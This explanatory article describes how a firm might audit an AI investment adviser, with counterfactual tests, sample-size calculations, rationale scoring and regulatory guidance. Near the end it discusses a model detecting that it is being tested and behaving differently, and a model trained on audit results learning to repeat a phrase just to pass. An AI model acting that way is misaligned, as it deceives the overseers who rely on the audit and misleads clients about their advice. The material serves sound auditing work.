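⌈450 / 1000⌉ + ⌈450 / 1000⌉ = 2, whereas ⌈900 / 1000⌉ = 1

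The brackets mean rounding up. The program rejects the split as an avoidable cost without needing to predict whether the shares will rise. In this example, both language models the researchers tested correctly placed one order.

The researchers then created 120 scenarios and ran five simulated advisers on each one five times, producing 3,000 recommendations. The advisers were simple programs, and four of them were built to fail in a particular way.

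| Simulated adviser | Validity | Agreement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the constraints | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Agrees with the fixed program but splits orders | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Changes its choices between runs | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Cites unsupported facts | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Spends too much cash | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The adviser that split orders agreed most with the fixed program and was perfectly stable, yet 42% of its recommendations broke a constraint. This shows that agreement and stability can't replace a validity check. The result doesn't measure how often real AI advisers make these mistakes.

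For that, the researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 harder scenarios, with cash amounts chosen to make the fees awkward. They ran each scenario three times with each of three prompts. The table gives the validity.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| With the rules stated in words | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| With the fee arithmetic already worked out | 1.00 | 0.99 |

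With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5's invalid answers included 29 costly splits and 18 orders below the $250 minimum, at which a $2.50 fee equals 1% of the order. Claude's main problem was that it gave no amounts in 30 of its 72 runs. When ordinary code did the fee arithmetic, GPT-5.5 made no errors and Claude made one, recommending a share the client already owned.

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from calculation and very few from judgement. The evidence supports this for fees, since stating the rules in words barely helped. But the scenarios were designed to make fee arithmetic difficult, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 gives valid advice in general. Nor does it mean that the advice suits the client, because the check doesn't cover whether someone four years from retirement should buy those shares at all.

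The check on cited facts is similarly limited, because it confirms only that each cited fact is in the case. Barbieri and colleagues describe it as a check on the faithfulness of explanations, but "because you retire in four years" would pass for the example client even if the retirement date had no effect on the 28%.

### When a fixed rule chooses the portfolio

A firm can go further and let ordinary code choose the whole portfolio, leaving the language model to interview the client and explain the result. Suppose the firm's rule gives each combination of risk answer and retirement date the figure it had in the earlier four-case example.

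The firm can now say exactly what would change the example client's 28%, with no random variation to average out. The result stays the same even if the provider retires the model, and an auditor can check it using the recorded answers and the saved rule.

This is a strong design for any firm that has to justify its advice, but the language model can still affect the portfolio through the interview. Suppose the client says "I don't want to lose what I have, but I know I need some growth". The rule gives 28% if the model records this as a cautious answer and 45% if it records it as a neutral one. The client may get the wrong portfolio even though the calculation is correct.

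The firm should therefore test the interview on invented conversations for which several people have agreed on the right answers. It can reword a conversation or change the client's name, and check that the recorded answer stays the same. Showing clients their recorded answers before the rule runs would also catch some mistakes.

The explanation needs its own test. The French robo-adviser in the earlier trial drew a chart directly from its scoring rule, but a language model writes new text each time and could still tell the example client only about retirement. Giving the model the calculated effects should help, and the firm can count how often the model's explanations name the larger effect. A fixed template would be safer, though it couldn't answer the client's follow-up questions. In the study of benefit rules described earlier, written rules determined every decision, but the models'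 explanations still often left out information an applicant needed.

The explanation can change the portfolio. If the model describes 28% as "missing out on growth", the client may switch to a bolder risk answer, and the rule will then correctly produce 45%. The firm can detect this only if it logs every version of the client's answers and what the model wrote before each change. It can also test the effect by randomly giving some clients a neutral template instead and comparing how often each group revises its answers.

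A fixed rule also ignores anything it has no field for. If the client mentions they will soon have to pay for a parent's care, the rule will still give 28%. The firm could have the model pass such clients to a human adviser, but then the model decides who gets the standard portfolio, and the firm has to test that decision too.

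## How would a firm combine the checks into one audit?

Suppose a mid-sized US bank plans to launch an AI adviser for 40,000 clients. It rents the language model, so it can't inspect the model's internals, but it controls the instructions, the research, the fund menu and the output filters. Before launch, it wants to know whether the right factors drive the recommendations and whether the adviser's stated reasons include them. The bank and its results are imaginary, but the sample sizes come from standard formulas.

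### Writing the rules first

The auditors start by sorting the possible drivers into three groups and giving each group a rule.

| Group | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Risk answer, retirement date, debts | Must move the shareholding in the right direction by a stated minimum |
| Permitted | A wish to avoid tobacco companies, a planned gift to a child | May move the recommendation if the rationale says so |
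| Forbidden | Gender, race, wording, menu order, the bank's profit on a fund | Must not move the average shareholding by more than 2 points |

The third rule needs a limit because no sample can show that an effect is exactly zero. The limit of two percentage points is a judgement the bank has to be willing to defend. For a client with $200,000, it allows the amount in shares to differ by up to $4,000 either way.

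The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. It suggests that a bank set an AI system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A bank could test "Moving retirement from four years away to fourteen raises the average shareholding by at least 3 points", but "The retirement date matters" is too vague. Under the framework, a bank may also treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. By the same logic, a recommendation of 28% in shares is a failure if the order of the menu produced it, even if that allocation suits the client.

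The auditors should write the rules down before they see any results. Bakshi and colleagues did this when they tested whether a clarifying question could steady a model's advice. Under one rule, the question had to change the advice to clients with a stable risk answer by less than 3 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average change was 2.8 points, but the 90% interval (the range of plausible values) extended to 3.5, so the model failed.

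The bank likewise passes a forbidden driver only if the whole interval is within the limit, and a required driver only if the whole interval is above the minimum. If it instead passed every forbidden driver that showed no statistically significant effect, the smallest and noisiest tests would be the easiest to pass.

### How many test clients?

The number of counterfactual pairs needed to detect an average shift is

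n = [ (a + b) × SD / d ]²

Here *d* is the smallest shift the bank wants to detect, and SD is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, *a* is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size *d* (80% power), *b* is 0.84.

The SD depends on the noise floor, so the bank measures that first. Suppose repeated runs of one case have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, as GPT-5.2's did in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 6.5 × √2 = 9.2. Clients also respond differently to the same change, which might bring the figure to 10. To detect a 2-point shift, the bank needs

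(2.80 × 10 / 2)² = 196

or about 200 clients.

However, with 20 factors to test, the bank could expect one false alarm even if none had any effect. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises *a* to 3.02 and the sample to about 370. The bank rounds this up to 400. With 400 clients, the 90% interval extends about 0.8 points on either side of the average, so a forbidden driver passes if its measured effect is below about 1.2 points.

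Adding clients is usually a better use of money than adding runs per client. If the bank averaged three runs of each version, it could detect the uncorrected 2-point shift with 86 clients instead of 196. But that would take 516 runs instead of 392, and the audit would cover a narrower range of client circumstances.

Yes-or-no results need larger samples. In the earlier brother-in-law example, 60 clients in 1,000 moved one way and 25 the other. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 540 clients, or just over 1,000 after the correction. The bank therefore uses 1,000 profiles for the two tests that record which fund the adviser picks.

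The bank can also stop a test early if the effect is already obvious. Checking the results twice raises the risk of a false positive, so the first check needs a stricter threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual threshold by the square root of the fraction of the sample used so far. Halfway through, the bank would need a shift of 3.02 / √0.5 = 4.28 standard errors, which is 3.0 points after 200 clients. After all 400, a shift of 1.5 points would be enough.

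Arcuschin and colleagues also dropped factors that had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The two stopping rules cut their model calls by about a third. The bank shouldn't drop forbidden drivers this way, because an effect unlikely to reach significance could still be larger than 2 points.

### Running the tests

The bank runs each of the 400 profiles twice unchanged and once with each of 18 changes, which makes 8,000 runs. The two fund-choice tests add 3,000. These 11,000 runs would cost about $23 at the price per request that Bakshi and colleagues paid, and about $1,150 even at 50 times that price.

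Several of the 18 changes test the same trait in different ways. In the hiring task Arcuschin and colleagues studied, some edits signalled gender with pronouns, some with first names and some with explicit labels. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across the versions the search flagged. The bank therefore tests gender with both labels and names.

The table shows some of the bank's invented results. Effects are average changes in the recommended shareholding, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

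| Change | Rule | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk answer from cautious to neutral | At least +10 | +18.0 (17.2 to 18.8) | Pass |
| Retirement from four years away to fourteen | At least +3 | +4.0 (3.2 to 4.8) | Pass |
| "I am a woman" to "I am a man" | Within 2 | +0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | Pass |
| A woman's name to a man's | Within 2 | +1.6 (0.8 to 2.4) | Fail |
| Same facts in other words | Within 2 | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.5) | Pass |
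| Menu in reverse order | Within 2 | −3.4 (−4.2 to −2.6) | Fail |

The name test fails because the true effect could be larger than 2 points. If the effect is 1.6 points, the bank would need about 1,700 profiles to bring the top of the interval down to 2. But the interval already excludes zero, so a pass on the larger sample would only confirm that names have a small effect. The bank would do better to remove names before messages reach the model, then test again.

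### Scoring the rationales

The auditors next draw 300 cautious clients at random. They run each client's case five times unchanged, five times with a neutral risk answer and five times with a later retirement date, for another 4,500 runs. With this much noise and five runs of each version, an effect on a single client must be at least about 11.5 points for the auditors to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They can therefore identify a dominant driver for one client, but they need averages across many clients to detect a weak driver.

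Suppose the risk answer clearly had more effect than the retirement date for 240 of the 300 clients. Two staff members read the rationales for those 240 clients and find that 220 mention retirement but only 90 mention the client's caution. The 150 rationales that don't mention caution include the example client's, which explained the 28% with "because you retire in four years".

A perfect score would still leave some doubt. If the auditors checked 300 affected clients and found no omissions, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time:

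0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

One percent of 40,000 affected clients is 400 people. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rationales checked, provided none has an omission. One omission in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The count should include only clients whose recommendation the driver affected. If the driver affected the recommendations of only 60 of the 300 clients, finding no omissions among those 60 gives an upper limit of about 5% on the omission rate.

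### Reading mixed results

Suppose the bank's investment experts also reviewed the 300 portfolios and found nearly all of them suitable. The product team could argue for launching, since the clients would get good portfolios. But half of these clients would misunderstand what would change their advice, and the bank can correct that before anyone relies on it.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Suitable portfolios, but rationales omit the main driver | Correct the rationales and score them again on new clients |
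| A forbidden driver with a known source | Change the design to remove the source |
| Failures confined to recognisable clients, such as bold ones who need the money in two years | Narrow the use and send those clients to a human adviser |
| Faithful rationales for unsuitable portfolios | Change the design, since a better explanation won't help |
| A forbidden driver that survives redesign, or widespread unsuitable advice | Withdraw the adviser |

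The bank delays the launch and makes three changes. It takes names out of messages. It has the model assess each fund separately, so there is no list order to favour. Shuffling the funds for each client would only have made the favoured fund random. Ordinary code now calculates the effects of the risk answer and the retirement date for the rationales, and a template states the larger effect first. The bank chose this over telling the model to mention caution because the model might then have mentioned it to everyone.

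After making these changes, the bank has to rerun the whole audit, because a fix can have side effects. When Bakshi and colleagues warned models that risk answers are unreliable, the average recommended shareholding rose by 3.1 to 8.8 points for six of the seven models. In a second set of profiles, which contained little besides the risk answer, the same warning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's average by 16.1 points. A firm that tested the warning only on detailed profiles would have missed this increase. Bakshi and colleagues recommend making any such adjustment in the software around the model instead of in the prompt, so that the firm can check it.

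### Sampling live cases and testing again

After launch, the auditors draw 300 live cases at random each quarter and replay them with details changed, on a copy of the system that can't place orders. They also examine complaints and unusual cases, but count these separately, because the limit of 3 divided by the number checked works only for a random sample. Returning clients are especially useful because the auditors can pair their old and new risk answers to see how much the advice changes, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest.

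A single test before launch isn't enough, because the adviser can change. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that model updates, prompts or third parties can alter a system's behaviour. According to The Paypers (2026), the FCA found that some UK firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

| Change | What the bank tests again |
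|---|---|
| Model or model version | Everything |
| Instructions or intake form | Everything, since either can alter how the model uses any client detail |
| Funds, charges or menu | Product and order tests, and suitability |
| Research sources | Tests that replace retrieved pages, and the main client details |
| Output filter | Figures and rationales for clients whose advice it edits |
| New powers, such as placing orders | Everything, with stricter limits |

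Steptoe points out that new powers can greatly change an agent's risk even if the model stays the same.

The bank may not know about every change, so each week it also runs each of 100 saved profiles once and compares the results with well-measured averages from launch. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points, this check has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 1.8 points. A 5% false-alarm rate means two or three false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a larger test before anyone shuts the adviser down.

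### Who should run the audit?

US banks have long had guidance on checking their models, but the current version excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 with the OCC and another federal agency, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance is non-binding and mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote explains that these technologies are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but says banks should use their own risk practices to decide how to control them.

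The guidance is still a good model for the audit. It calls for "effective challenge" from subject experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. They normally validate a model before its first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Internal auditors generally check whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it.

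The OCC framework covers generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) says that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, however sophisticated the technology is. An AI adviser that places trades would therefore need more scrutiny than one whose recommendations a client can reject. The framework creates no new requirements, and according to Steptoe, the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

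In the example bank, a small validation team writes the test profiles, runs the tests and reports to the chief risk officer, who can block the launch. The product team supplies a copy of the system and makes the fixes, but doesn't choose the profiles or score the rationales. Lawyers help decide which drivers are forbidden. Once a year, internal audit checks whether the validation team followed the rules it had written in advance.

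The authority to delay the launch is probably the hardest part to secure. The product team can point out that the recommended portfolios are suitable and ask why a wrong explanation should hold up a profitable service. If the validation team can only advise, it will often lose that argument.

A smaller firm could hire outside testers, but the Federal Reserve expects banks, in its guidance, to oversee such work and make it part of their own risk management.

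### What to demand from the vendor

The Federal Reserve says a bank should validate a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds its code or data. For an AI adviser, much of this depends on the contract. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* (2026), which summarises advice from the law firm Polsinelli, says a vendor can switch the underlying model under a contract signed before anyone considered the possibility. Polsinelli recommends terms on notice of material changes and incidents, audit rights, cooperation with investigations, and liability for harm to customers. Steptoe also points to limits on using bank data to train models.

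For this audit, the bank needs those terms to be specific:

- The vendor names the exact model version and gives enough notice of any change for the bank to finish a full audit first.
- The bank can send thousands of invented clients through a test system that matches the live one.
- The logs record each request as the model received it, with the settings.
- The vendor doesn't train on the bank's requests, including the audit's test profiles and results.

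A mid-sized bank may not have the bargaining power to get all four. Without the first, it would have to rely on its weekly test to detect a change, and clients could receive altered advice in the meantime.

### What the audit can miss

An invented profile usually states each fact once and clearly. Real clients contradict themselves, leave things out and change their minds. Realistic detail can matter a great deal, as it did in the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks. The bank can build some of its profiles from real conversations with identifying details changed. It can also compare the advice given to invented and real clients with the same form answers. If the invented clients get 45% in shares on average and the real ones get 38%, something in the real conversations is moving the advice.

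Long conversations are harder to vary. If the auditor changes the client's first message, the adviser may ask a different question, and the scripted reply would no longer fit. The auditor could keep the conversation fixed until the last message, but would miss any effect on the questions the adviser asks. A second language model could instead play the client from a list of facts, though this adds noise. If the noise raised the standard deviation of repeated runs from 6.5 to 10 points, the bank would need about 800 profiles instead of 370.

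A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It receives each request separately, so it can't compare the 400 similar cases, but a tidy profile that ends with "I am a woman" may still look like a test. To check for this, the auditor can mix test messages with real ones and have a language model sort them. If it does much better than chance, the test messages need rewriting. If it does no better than chance, that is only weak evidence that the adviser can't detect the test, because the adviser might respond to a cue that the sorting model missed.

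The bank can also spoil the audit by training the model on the audit's results. Suppose the product team adds "because you gave a cautious answer" to each of the 150 rationales that failed, then fine-tunes the model on them. The model would score better on similar clients. But it might have learned only to use that phrase, and could give caution as the reason to a client whose debts had changed the figure.

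Repeated attempts cause a milder version of the same problem. If an adviser that hasn't improved has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten attempts with slightly different prompts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. The validation team should therefore give the product team one set of profiles to practise on and keep another set secret for the release decision. Once the product team has seen the results on the secret profiles, the validation team needs new ones for the next decision.
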